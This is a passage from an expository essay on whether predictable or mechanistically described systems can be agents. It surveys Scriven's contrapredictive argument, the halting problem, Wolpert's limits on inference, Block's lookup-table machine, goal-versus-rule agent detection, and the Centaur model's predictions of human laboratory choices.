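Because the friend always does the opposite of what the predictor expects, a bystander who knows the prediction can name the friend's order if there are only two dishes. With twenty dishes, the bystander can rule out only the predicted one, and the friend may want to defy the bystander as well. The friend can also defy statistical forecasts. If the predictor concludes that the friend will have soup on 70 per cent of days, the friend can have it on 30 per cent.

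A sceptic might also doubt that anyone can defy a prediction based on full knowledge. Scriven answers with an experiment on himself. Somebody announces a guess about whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns the other way. The sceptic could reply that an all-knowing psychologist would have predicted the direction he actually turned, and that he couldn't have defied *that* prediction. But there are only two directions, so each guess has an even chance of matching the psychologist's prediction. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses he defied matched it is 1 in 1,024.

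Scriven thinks his argument shows that determinism doesn't imply predictability, even in principle. He doesn't think it puts behaviour beyond science, because someone can still explain exactly why a person made a choice after they have made it. He accepts that a programmer could easily make a computer contrapredictive, so that it aims to do something other than what was predicted. His argument therefore applies to any system with that aim and enough information to work out the prediction, although the title of his paper mentions only human behaviour.

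### Can both sides finish?

Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a hidden assumption in this proof. They call the two parties the predictor and the avoider. The predictor's failure is interesting only if the predictor had everything needed to succeed, including enough time and computing power. Scriven's proof also requires the avoider to have enough time and computing power to duplicate the prediction. But how much each needs depends on how much calculating the other does, because each is trying to work out the result of the other's calculation.

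Scriven assumes that the predictor and the avoider can both have enough calculation available to finish. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise. Whether it is true depends on how quickly the amount each needs grows with the amount the other has. Suppose each needs 100 steps plus half the number that the other has. If both have 200 steps, both can finish, so the premise is true. Now suppose each needs one step more than the other has. If the predictor has 1,000 steps, the avoider needs 1,001, but then the predictor needs 1,002. No pair of numbers is enough for both, so the premise is false.

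Lewis and Richardson draw these two situations as diagrams, with the avoider's amount of calculation on the horizontal axis and the predictor's on the vertical axis. Each diagram marks the region where the predictor finishes and the region where the avoider finishes. If the premise is true, the regions overlap in the upper right, where both parties have plenty of computing power, and if it is false, they don't overlap. They compare this to two countries that each decide how many weapons they need by counting the other's. There may or may not be a level that satisfies both.

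They see no reason to accept the premise, and they think its strange conclusion is a good reason to reject it. In a deterministic world they must be right. If both parties had complete information, made no mistakes and finished in time, the predictor would derive a true prediction and the avoider would make it false, which is a contradiction. So at least one of them doesn't finish. If only the predictor finishes, the avoider has no prediction to defy and the predictor is right. If the predictor doesn't finish, it has to guess.

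Reversing the prediction to allow for the avoider's defiance doesn't help the predictor either. An avoider who can finish the calculation will duplicate that reversal and any further ones, then defy the final prediction.

Lewis and Richardson accept that for every possible predictor there is some possible avoider it can't predict. Scriven wanted to show that there is some possible avoider that *no* predictor can predict. The first claim doesn't imply the second, just as every whole number has a larger one but no whole number is larger than all the others. Scriven compares his result to Gödel's theorem, which shows that every mathematical system of a certain kind leaves some statement unprovable, even though a stronger system may prove it. That comparison supports only the claim that Lewis and Richardson accept.

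An avoider with no limit, who could put off choosing until the calculation was done, would outlast any predictor with a limit. But if an avoider can be unlimited, so can a predictor. When the two meet, both calculate forever unless the Compatibility Premise is true after all, and Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle. So Scriven has not shown that anyone is unpredictable regardless of who is predicting. An avoider is unpredictable only to particular predictors, and a better-equipped one may succeed.

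### When the predictor has to speak first

Rummens and Cuypers get round this problem by making the predictor reveal the prediction, which leaves the avoider nothing to duplicate. A predictor must print either 0 or 1 at 11:59, and at noon another system chooses 0 or 1. Call the prediction P and the action A. The prediction is correct if

P = A.

The system reads the printout and always does the opposite, so

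A = not-P.

Putting these together gives

P = not-P.

If P is 0, the equation becomes 0 = 1, and if P is 1, it becomes 1 = 0. Neither value solves it, so every prediction is wrong.

The predictor's speed no longer matters, because even if it calculates infinitely fast, the system still has a whole minute to read one digit. The time of the prediction has to be fixed. Otherwise the predictor could wait until the system no longer had time to react, which would hardly count as predicting.

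The system's action is still determinate. Suppose the predictor prints 0 whenever it can't find a solution. Anyone who knows the set-up can then work out in advance that P will be 0 and A will be 1. But nobody can use this knowledge to correct the printout, because if the predictor printed 1 instead, the system would choose 0.

An external predictor does not have this problem. In a deterministic universe, the initial state U<sub>0</sub> fixes both the printout, P = g(U<sub>0</sub>), and the action, A = h(U<sub>0</sub>), for some functions g and h. The external predictor works out both values and sets its own prediction, P*, equal to A, which is 1 in the example. It can do this because nothing in the universe depends on P*. The embedded predictor's prediction is P itself, which the initial state has already fixed, so the prediction is correct only if P happens to equal A.

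Embedded predictors often succeed because their predictions barely affect what they predict. Astronomers, for example, can ignore the gravitational effect of their computers on Jupiter. In other cases the prediction does affect the outcome, but in a way that helps make the prediction true. If a system always does whatever is predicted on the printout, then A = P and any prediction is correct.

Rummens and Cuypers say that this kind of unpredictability is neither sufficient nor necessary for freedom. A simple machine can defy predictions, and someone who helps a neighbour mend a shed, as everyone expected, may still have chosen to do so. But they suggest that people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over predictions that reach them. For example, a customer might go along with a salesman's prediction until she discovers that he is using it to manipulate her. This is closer to agency than automatic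 defiance, because the customer has a reason to refuse. Such control is still compatible with determinism, and a programmer could build a simple version of it.

In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács objects that they ignore the case where the predictor and the agent are the same. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Takács also argues that once a prediction affects an agent, the predictor and the agent form a single system, so the predictor is trying to predict itself. Takács concludes that the impossibility of doing this refutes "scientific determinism", defined in the paper as the claim that a predictor inside the world could calculate every event. Refuting that claim does not refute determinism in the ordinary sense, as the example with the default prediction shows.

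### A box with two lights

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, reduces an agent that defies predictions to a box with a red light and a green light. When someone enters a prediction of which light will flash, the box flashes the other one. Anyone who knows basic electronics could build this "counterpredictive device", and Newton's laws don't rule it out.

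The box makes the puzzle more acute, because a predictor who knows the laws and the complete state of the world at some past time ought to be able to calculate which light will flash. Ismael answers that determinism does not imply that a predictor inside the world could have this knowledge. In Newton's physics, no list of past events settles what happens next, because an object that isn't on the list might interfere. The predictor must also know that the list is complete, and no amount of observing particular things can prove that.

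The problem is easier to see in relativity, where nothing travels faster than light. Suppose the predictor stands next to the box at 11:59, and a spacecraft five light-minutes away emitted a flash of light at 11:55. The flash reaches the box at noon and could affect it, but no trace of the flash could have reached the predictor by 11:59. However early the predictor starts collecting information, some influences will reach the box only after the prediction.

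In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst thinks this explains too little. A predictor who can't *know* that the list is complete might still guess correctly that it is. Dorst also imagines a universe that is a cellular automaton, like Frosini's, with clearly labelled edges. A creature in this universe might explore the whole grid and work out its complete state at some past moment. In either case the predictor has all the correct information, and the box will still falsify the prediction. Dorst's own solution depends on the theory that laws of nature are just summaries of everything that ever happens. The failed prediction is then part of what the true laws summarise, so the predictor can't have had the right laws.

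A simpler answer may be that the predictor isn't missing any facts, but any prediction it prints will be wrong. In the example with the default prediction, a predictor with all the right information could conclude that the printout will say 0 and the system will choose 1. (If the system could also respond to the predictor's private conclusion, the predictor couldn't reach a correct conclusion either.) Dorst accepts that a correct prediction is logically impossible here, but would still prefer an explanation of why.

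Ismael also attributes the failure to predictions interfering with what they predict, and this part of her account is more informative about agents. If a computer is asked, "What answer are you about to display?", whatever it displays will be correct. Ismael thinks that someone making a decision is in a similar position. If the friend at lunch wonders, "What will I decide to order?", whatever they decide will be the right answer, and waiting to find out won't help. The friend can therefore choose the answer whose results they like best. The box can't do this, because its response to each prediction is fixed and it has no preference between red and green.

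### The halting problem

A related result in computer science concerns whether a program eventually stops or runs forever. A program that counts down from ten stops at zero, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number never stops. It is often hard to tell whether a program will stop. Running it for a week settles the question only if it stops in that time, because a program that is still running might stop on the eighth day or never.

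The halting problem is to write a program that takes the text of any program and any input, and always reports correctly whether the given program will stop on that input. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no such program is possible.

To see why, suppose that somebody has written Checker. A programmer could then use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program and runs Checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If Checker reports that the program would stop, Contrary goes into an endless loop, and if Checker reports that it would run for ever, Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what Checker reports it will do, so Checker's report is wrong.

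Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, apply the same reasoning to choices. Suppose a program A can predict whether any agent will choose 0 or 1 in response to any input. They write A(p; p) for its prediction of what the agent with program p will choose when the input is p itself. They then define an agent R that does the opposite:

R(p) = 1 if A(p; p) = 0

R(p) = 0 if A(p; p) = 1

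Putting R in place of p gives

R(R) = 1 if A(R; R) = 0

R(R) = 0 if A(R; R) = 1.

So A is wrong about R whichever answer it gives. Nayakar and Srikanth conclude that A must run for ever without giving an answer.

But in that case R never chooses, because it can't act until A has produced a prediction. R escapes prediction only because it and A are each waiting for the other. The same thing happened when Lewis and Richardson's unlimited avoider met an unlimited predictor.

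Nayakar and Srikanth suggest that free will depends on something uncomputable, and that AI may therefore be unable to simulate it. The argument about R can't establish this, because if A is a computer program, then so is R, and R does nothing that a machine couldn't do.

Turing's proof shows that no single method can correctly tell, for every program, whether it stops, but it doesn't identify a program that nobody can predict. Any particular program, run on a particular input, either stops or runs for ever. So either a trivial program that always prints "it stops" or one that always prints "it runs for ever" is right about that case, though we may not know which. Similarly, the argument about choices shows that no program can predict every possible agent, but it doesn't show that any particular agent is unpredictable.

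Even this limit disappears when the prediction has a deadline. To predict what a computer program will have chosen by noon, someone with a faster computer can run it for as many steps as it will have completed by then. The run will show either the program's choice or that it won't have made one by noon.

Ismael discusses an argument by Seth Lloyd that the halting problem helps explain why we think we are free. According to Lloyd, no general technique can tell us in advance whether we will reach a decision, and predicting what we will decide usually takes at least as much work as deciding. Ismael thinks computation is irrelevant, because even someone with a quick and accurate way to simulate their own choice of lunch could look at the result and order something else.

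### Two computers that predict each other

In *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*, the physicist David Wolpert proved a limit that doesn't depend on endless calculation. The theorem concerns two computers that must each answer a question about the other by a fixed time. It assumes that any input to one can occur with any input to the other.

Call the computers Ann and Ben. Ann's question is "Will Ben answer yes?", and Ben's is "Will Ann answer no?" Suppose both answer correctly. If Ann answers yes, then Ben answers yes, so Ann answers no. If Ann answers no, then Ben answers no, so Ann doesn't answer no. Both cases are contradictory, so at least one computer must be wrong.

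The result holds even if the computers are infinitely fast, have no contact after they start, or receive the correct answer as part of their input. It also applies to a computer and its copy, so a design can't be infallible if the universe has room for a second computer of the same design. But one computer can predict another perfectly as long as the second can't also predict the first. Wolpert describes a chain in which one computer predicts a second, which predicts a third.

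*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) shows that devices for prediction, observation and memory share the same mathematical structure, and proves limits on them that don't depend on the exact laws of physics. Wolpert concludes that, in a limited sense, Laplace was wrong to claim that enough knowledge of the present would allow perfect prediction of the future, even in a universe with no chaos and no quantum mechanics. He also proves that no universe can contain more than one "strong inference device", which is roughly the counterpart, among these devices, of a computer that can run any program.

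Here too, the two computers cannot both be right about everything. The theorem doesn't identify which of them will make a mistake, and the mistakes could be very rare. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) adds that although every such device has some question it cannot answer correctly, a second device may be able to answer that question. This is again the weaker of the two claims that Lewis and Richardson distinguished. The theorem also has little to do with intelligence, since Ann and Ben could be small circuits that output a single bit.

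### Alice keeps quiet

Aaronson gives little weight to arguments like these because they don't rule out Alice predicting Bob, as long as she has slightly more computing power than he does and keeps her prediction to herself.

Alice may be able to predict Bob despite the time hierarchy theorem, which is, roughly, the result that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. The theorem implies that no general shortcut can simulate every program in far fewer steps than the program itself takes. But Alice doesn't need a shortcut if she can run the simulation faster than Bob runs. Aaronson points out that a program taking n<sup>2.0001</sup> steps can simulate any program that takes n<sup>2</sup> steps, where n measures the size of the input. If Bob takes an hour to decide, and Alice can run an accurate simulation of him at twice his speed, she will know his decision after half an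 hour.

She can also prove afterwards that she knew what Bob would do, either by using a sealed envelope or by sending him an encrypted prediction before he acts and giving him the key later. Aaronson thinks that if she did this reliably, Bob's view of himself would probably change as much as if he had known the predictions beforehand.

This seems right, and it removes most of the unpredictability. If Alice keeps her prediction to herself, Bob can't behave like Ismael's box. He could try Scriven's strategy and work out her prediction for himself, but he would need all her information and enough computing power to duplicate her calculation in time. Even if he had both, Alice could switch to a faster computer. The halting problem doesn't make Bob unpredictable if he has to decide by a fixed time, and Wolpert's theorem does so only if he can also predict Alice infallibly.

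Bob could still let a quantum random-number generator choose for him, as Scriven suggests. Alice could then predict only the odds, however powerful her computer was. This limit is real, but it isn't specific to agents, since a vending machine could also use such a generator. Aaronson, moreover, asks only that a prediction give reliable odds.

Ismael's point about missing information also holds if Alice doesn't tell Bob her prediction, since something she couldn't have known about might always reach him before he decides. Alice therefore can't be certain, but she may still be right nearly every time. A flash from a distant spacecraft, for example, is unlikely to affect what Bob has for lunch. Aaronson bases his own case for Knightian freedom on a different obstacle, which is that Alice may be unable to learn enough about Bob himself.

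Alice certainly can't always *tell* Bob the truth about what he will do. If he is determined to defy her and she has to name one of his options, whatever she says will be false. But this doesn't prevent scientists from modelling him. Even Ismael's box has a complete input-output model, in which "red" produces green and "green" produces red. In the model, a prediction that reaches the box is just another input. A model of Bob could likewise include his response to anything Alice might say, and it could be complete even if none of the predictions she could announce would come true.

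## Whether a complete input-output model leaves out the agent

A complete model of Bob could be a list of everything that might happen to him and what he would do in each case. Step 2 of the four-step argument implies that if anyone had such a list, Bob would be a mechanism. Philosophers, however, have mostly discussed such lists to ask whether a machine that used one would be intelligent.

### Block's machine

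The American philosopher Ned Block describes the best-known machine of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He starts with all the conversations that two parties could type in an hour, taking turns of one sentence each. English has a finite number of words, so their number is finite, though very large. A team of programmers picks out the conversations in which the second party's remarks are all sensible and records them on tape. To keep the remarks consistent, the programmers might choose the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give at a teletype.

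The machine has very little to do:

1. The judge types a sentence.
2. The machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
3. The judge types a reply.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth, and so on.

The machine would respond sensibly to anything the judge typed, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones's brilliant games are no evidence that he is clever.

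Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about. He accepts that intelligent beings may think differently from humans. Suppose we got to know some Martians, enjoyed their films and published their articles in our journals, and then psychologists found that Martian minds work quite differently from ours. Block says it would be crude chauvinism to decide that the Martians weren't intelligent after all. He objects to the machine because its processing is so elementary, though he admits that he can't say exactly what else intelligence requires.

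*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees with him that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour is responsible, not its internal processing. One possible fault in what the machine types is that it would know nothing about this morning's news. Block replies that an intelligent person might not know the news either, and that the programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard none for 25 years.

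But even Crusoe receives sensory input, such as the sight of rain. To deal with such cases, Block imagines a robot whose list pairs sequences of sensory inputs with movements. If its eyes work like cameras and produce pictures made of black and white dots, it can receive only a finite number of picture sequences in a given time, so the programmers could in principle list them all. Anyone who wants to find the fault in the robot's behaviour must therefore name something a person would do that nobody could have put on the list, which is difficult if the person has finite senses and a finite life.

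### How long the list would be

The list would be absurdly long. Suppose the judge types only 100 words, which would take less than a minute to say, and chooses each one from a vocabulary of 10,000. The number of possible inputs is

10,000<sup>100</sup> = (10<sup>4</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>400</sup>.

The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. If each atom could store one entry, the list would need all of them at 20 words, because 10,000<sup>20</sup> is 10<sup>80</sup>.

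Most of these inputs are nonsense, but excluding them still leaves too many. If only ten words made sense at each point, there would still be 10<sup>100</sup> inputs. Block suggests using Basic English, which has 850 words, but that still allows about 10<sup>293</sup> inputs of 100 words. He also discusses an estimate for a full hour's test, in which the two parties type about 100 sentences of 20 words each. If there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of that length, there are 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations.

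The mathematician Max Newman raised a lookup-table objection nearly thirty years before Block, in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), the BBC radio discussion in which Turing spoke of "donkey-work". According to Proudfoot, Turing answered that his imitation game was a test of real-world machines. She bases the actual-world condition in her reading of the test on this reply.

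Block is not much troubled by the size of his machine. He is attacking the claim that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever a judge might type. Because this is a claim about what intelligence is, he needs only a logically possible machine to refute it. He adds that the machine might even be physically possible, if matter somewhere in the universe is infinitely divisible and can store unlimited information in a small space.

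Turing and Block can both be right. Turing's reply is about what we should conclude when a machine passes his test. Nobody can build the full list, so a machine that talks sensibly for hours about any subject is almost certainly doing something more complicated than looking up answers. Block's argument is about whether talking sensibly is all there is to being intelligent. Someone who thinks it is can't answer Block by pointing to the size of the list, because the imaginary machine would still talk sensibly and so would count as intelligent on their view.

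### What follows about Aunt Bertha

If Block is right, a person and a lookup table can produce the same behaviour, so behaviour alone doesn't settle whether something is an agent. It doesn't follow that someone whose behaviour matches an accurate table is no more than a table.

Suppose the programmers have a perfect theory of Aunt Bertha and use it to record what she would type in every possible conversation. The machine can then give all her answers by looking them up. When a judge asks Bertha herself about her nephew, she still remembers him and decides how much to tell. The record predicts her answers, but she doesn't use it to produce them, just as a tide table gives the time of every high water next year without causing the tides.

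In the forum post *prediction and capacity to represent*, sbenthall (2014) made a version of the mistaken inference, writing that when somebody is utterly predictable to us, they are following "a simple algorithm". Several commenters objected that people can predict things without knowing what is inside them. One said they couldn't build or repair an engine, but almost nothing their car did could surprise them. Another mentioned drug trials, which can show that a drug works even if it doesn't work the way its designers intended.

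Block's example is a problem for step 2, because Bertha and the machine have the same complete input-output model. If she is intelligent and the machine isn't, the existence of the model can't be what makes something unintelligent. A critic of Block might say that the machine is intelligent too, but then something completely predictable is intelligent, and the four-step argument still fails. A defender of the argument could insist that neither is intelligent, but would then have to explain what Bertha lost and when, given that the programmers might have finished their list without telling her.

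The defender might answer that the list only revealed that Bertha had been following fixed rules all along. This is a better reply, but it makes the defender's case depend on the fixed rules rather than on prediction. The defender would then need a separate argument that nothing that follows fixed rules can be an agent.

The list does leave out the reasons for its entries, as the predictions of Aaronson's machine would. We also couldn't learn from it how Bertha would behave after a stroke, unless the programmers had included strokes among the inputs. Someone who knew how she worked might be able to predict the effects of each kind of damage, just as a mechanic can predict what will happen if a particular hose splits.

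A practical predictor would calculate Bertha's answers instead of storing them. Block considers a computer that calculates the path of every particle in a person's body and uses the result to control a robot. The robot would behave exactly as the person would, but Block suspects that it wouldn't be intelligent, because the computer would only be calculating where particles go when the person would be doing philosophy. He takes the same view of a computer that simulates the person's nerve cells or psychology, though he admits he hasn't fully argued for this.

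Aaronson, on the other hand, found no practical difference between a perfect predictor of Alice and a second Alice. He and Block therefore disagree about whether the predictor thinks. Neither gives a reason to believe that Alice stops thinking when somebody switches the predictor on. Similarly, the predictions of Dennett's Martian don't change the Gardners' dinner guest.

### Comparing a goal with a rule

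We might still want a way to tell agents from mechanisms, even if predicting agents doesn't turn them into mechanisms. *Agents and Devices*, by Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg, compares how well a goal and a rule account for the same behaviour. In its experiments, a yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right on a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle's behaviour can be described by its goal, which is the balloon it is heading for, or by a rule that gives its next move from its last move and whatever is directly in front of it.

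To illustrate the calculation, suppose the triangle has taken ten steps along a narrow corridor towards the red balloon but hasn't reached it yet, and the other three balloons are behind it.

- **Goal:** There are four balloons, so each gets a prior weight of 1/4. We don't know in advance how often the triangle makes mistakes. Averaged over all possible error rates, the probability of ten correct steps in a row is 1/11. Multiplying these gives 1/44. (The other balloons add almost nothing.)
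- **Rule:** The triangle met the same situation ten times, with an empty square ahead and the last move forwards. We don't know in advance how likely it is to make each of its four possible moves in that situation. Averaged over all the possibilities, the probability of ten forward moves is 1/286.

If we thought at the start that an agent and a device were equally likely, the probability of an agent is now

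(1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286) ≈ 0.87.

Now suppose that only the red balloon's position changes, so that all four balloons are behind the triangle as it takes the same ten steps. The rule predicts the steps as well as before. Under the goal-based description, every step is a mistake, and the probability of the whole sequence falls to about 1 in 650,000. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then less than one in a thousand.

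*Agents and Devices* reports results for longer paths, including these:

| What the triangle did | Better description | How many times better |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Rule | More than 250 million |
| Went straight to a balloon | Goal | About 940 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Goal | About 98,000 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Rule | About 12 |

The last result shows a limitation of the method, which has to pick one of the two descriptions even though neither accounts well for random movement. It scores the rule slightly higher. The choice also depends on what sorts of goals are included. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for a different one. The goal-based description was hundreds of trillions of times better when the goal could change, but the rule was about a trillion times better when the goal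 had to stay the same throughout.

This sort of comparison can't distinguish Aunt Bertha from Block's machine, because it uses only behaviour, and they behave the same way. It does show that a purely reactive system can still be easiest to describe by its goal. The paper's example is AlphaGo's move-proposing network, which plays Go at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while its goal is just to win at Go.

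The same system can be correctly described both as an agent and as an input-output device. A rule that predicts an agent perfectly may contain the agent's goal, since a program made up of a goal and a method for pursuing it is also a rule for turning inputs into outputs. *Agents and Devices* points out that, if we ignore computing time, describing an agent as a device in this way makes the program longer by at most a fixed amount.

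### Agents that must know about the world

An agent might also differ from a mere list of responses by knowing something about its surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any system good at a wide enough range of tasks must contain such knowledge in some form.

The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent can get from any state to any other. It receives goals with up to n stages, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the maximum failure rate. A "world model" here means a set of estimates of the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another.

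The proof shows how to work out those probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a stiff door opens on 70 per cent of pushes and then swings shut. For its next ten pushes, the agent can step left and aim for the door to open at most r times, or step right and aim for it to open more than r times. If r is 6, the chance of more than six openings is 65 per cent, so a perfect agent steps right. If r is 7, the chance of more than seven openings is only 38 per cent, so it steps left. Someone who has never seen the door can infer from this switch that it opens about seven times in ten. More pushes make the estimate more precise.

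Writing P for the true probability and P̂ for the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with a probability of one half and an optimal agent, the error is at most 0.1 if n is 51 and at most 0.01 if n is 5,001. We can recover an accurate model even from an agent with a high failure rate, if it can handle long enough goals.

They also tested the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the conditions of the theorem. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and the errors shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

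The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. If one button usually opens a door and another rarely does, such an agent needs to know only which button is better. It would make the same choice whether the better button worked 60 or 90 per cent of the time, so nobody could work out the figure by watching it choose.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. The failure rate must be below one half, because otherwise an agent could choose between the two goals by tossing a coin and reveal nothing.

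The extended theorem holds even if every state of the environment looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that for the goals used in the proof, the agent only has to make the right first choice and can then move at random. It may achieve a goal without noticing. If we defined the goals by what the agent observes, the agent could perform perfectly without knowing the underlying environment.

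Both theorems apply however the agent works, so a lookup table that gave good enough actions for all these goals would also contain a world model. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the agent's choices encode the model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Bertha and a table of her actions could both encode the fact that the door sticks, even if only Bertha thinks about the door.

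Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, give the example of someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. An input-output table for this decision would need a separate entry for every combination of weather, bus delays, timing and goals. They consider such a table infeasible in any complex setting. A realistic agent has to represent general facts instead, such as that rain makes walking less attractive.

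Adlam and colleagues require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to compare the likely results of different actions, and reliably take the best one. A lookup table fails this test because it compares nothing. A person whose actions someone else can predict perfectly may still pass, and Adlam and colleagues say explicitly that the decision process may be deterministic. Their test concerns what happens inside the agent, so we can't tell from an input-output model whether something passes.

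### Systems that change their own rules

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* also looks inside the system. It argues that definitions based on behaviour confuse agents with good imitations, and sorts systems by how they process information:

- **Class I** systems react to the present input and have no memory. Simple reflexes belong here.
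- **Class II** systems have a memory, but a fixed rule governs how they respond. An example is the memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it received earlier.
- **Class III** systems change their own rule as a result of what they have done.

For Class III, the paper gives two equations. Leaving out random noise, they are

R<sub>t</sub> = T<sub>t</sub>(I<sub>t</sub>)

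T<sub>t+1</sub> = G(T<sub>t</sub>, R<sub>t</sub>).

Here I<sub>t</sub> is the input at time t, R<sub>t</sub> is the response and T<sub>t</sub> is the rule that turns the input into the response. G produces the next rule from the present rule and response. For example, if a dog barks at the postman and he goes away, it may bark sooner next time.

The paper proposes that only Class III systems can be agents, but it doesn't claim that all of them are. One of its Class III examples is a simulated memristor that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity in response to its recent activity. Under a regularly alternating voltage, an ordinary memristor kept repeating the same pattern, while the pattern of the self-adjusting one gradually shifted. Few people would call the self-adjusting memristor an agent, so being in Class III can't be sufficient for agency.

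Block's machine fails the condition, because nothing that happens in a conversation changes the recorded list or the way the machine searches it. This agrees with Block's verdict. However, the line between Class II and Class III depends on what we count as the rule. G never changes, so we could treat T<sub>t</sub> as part of the system's memory and G as part of a larger, fixed rule. The adaptive system would then fit Class II. The thermostat is also hard to place, because the paper uses it as its main example of Class I but lists a "bang-bang" thermostat, which switches fully on or off, under Class II.

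Anyone who knows G, the starting rule and the inputs can calculate every response of a Class III system, apart from the noise. So even if agents must be able to change their own rules, they could still have complete input-output models.

### What people think about predicted choices

Philosophical arguments often appeal to what we would say about a perfectly predictable person, and some researchers have asked people directly. In *It's OK if "My Brain Made Me Do It"*, Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014) described a future brain scanner that lets neuroscientists predict all of a person's decisions before she is aware of making them. Most participants said she still had free will and was responsible for her actions. Their answers changed when the neuroscientists could also use the technology to manipulate her decisions. The results were similar when mind readers made the predictions instead of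 neuroscientists.

These findings count against the claim that free will, as people ordinarily understand it, requires unpredictability. They also suggest why a perfect predictor might seem threatening. Someone who can predict all of a person's decisions may be in a good position to control them, so people imagining such a predictor can easily confuse prediction with control.

Other experiments give some support to Turing's remark that we are less tempted to see intelligence in things we can predict. Waytz and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, varied how predictable gadgets seemed, and people were more inclined to credit a gadget with a mind when it seemed unpredictable. In a further study, thinking of a thing in human terms made it seem more predictable and easier to understand. This second result fits Dennett's view that we attribute beliefs and wishes to things in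 order to predict them.

The participants in the two sets of results were judging different things, which may explain why the results look inconsistent. People who read about the scanner knew its subject was a human being and had plenty of reasons to think she made choices. People who read about a gadget had much less evidence to judge by, so unpredictability may have influenced them more.

In either case, such judgments are poor evidence of whether a particular thing is an agent. Behaving erratically doesn't give an alarm clock a mind. Block gives the example of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist with about 200 lines of code. It looked for words such as "father" and answered with stock phrases like "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Conversely, Block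 suspects that some judges would reject an intelligent machine merely because it had a machine-like style of thinking.

If intelligence is response-dependent, as Proudfoot believes Turing held, people's judgments matter more, but not every judgment counts. The interrogator in Turing's game can ask about almost any subject, and so has a much better chance of detecting a program like ELIZA than someone who reads a short description of a gadget.

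## How well people, animals and AI systems are predicted in practice

Researchers can measure how predictable a person, an animal or a program is, but a score is hard to interpret on its own. A forecaster who says "no rain" every day in a desert will nearly always be right. We also need to know what the predictor had to predict, how far ahead and from what information, and how well a crude guess would have done.

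### The next choice in an experiment

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the broadest attempts to predict people's behaviour in laboratories. The researchers compiled Psych-101, a dataset of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made more than ten million choices, with each participant's session written out in plain English. They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B further on this data to predict the participants' choices, and named the resulting model Centaur.

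Many of these experiments use "bandits", which are imaginary slot machines. A participant might have to try two of them to find out which pays out more often. Centaur predicts one choice at a time, giving each option a probability based on the instructions and everything the participant has done and won so far. The participants had finished the experiments long before Centaur made its predictions, so they could not react to them.

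If p is the probability that Centaur gave to what the person actually chose, the score for that choice is

−ln p.

Lower scores are better. A model scores 0.22 if it gave a probability of 80 per cent to what a person did, 0.69 if it gave 50 per cent and 2.30 if it gave 10 per cent. Binz and colleagues kept a tenth of the participants out of the training data and tested Centaur on them. It averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. Centaur was clearly better but far from exact, as it typically gave about 64 per cent to what people did and the other models gave 56 or 57 per cent.

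The comparison may also make Centaur look better than it is. Psychologists usually fit a specialised model to some of one person's choices and test it on that person's other choices. Here the specialised models had to predict people whose choices they had not been fitted to. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that this puts them at a disadvantage.

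Binz and colleagues also tried experiments that were not in the training data:

| Experiment | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step choices | A story about magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| "Maggie's farm" | Three bandits, when the training data had only two or more than three | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic problems based on a law-school entrance test | The whole subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

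Scores cannot be compared across rows, because a task with more options is harder to predict. Centaur did best in every row, but on the logic problems it typically assigned a probability of only about 19 per cent to the answer people chose.

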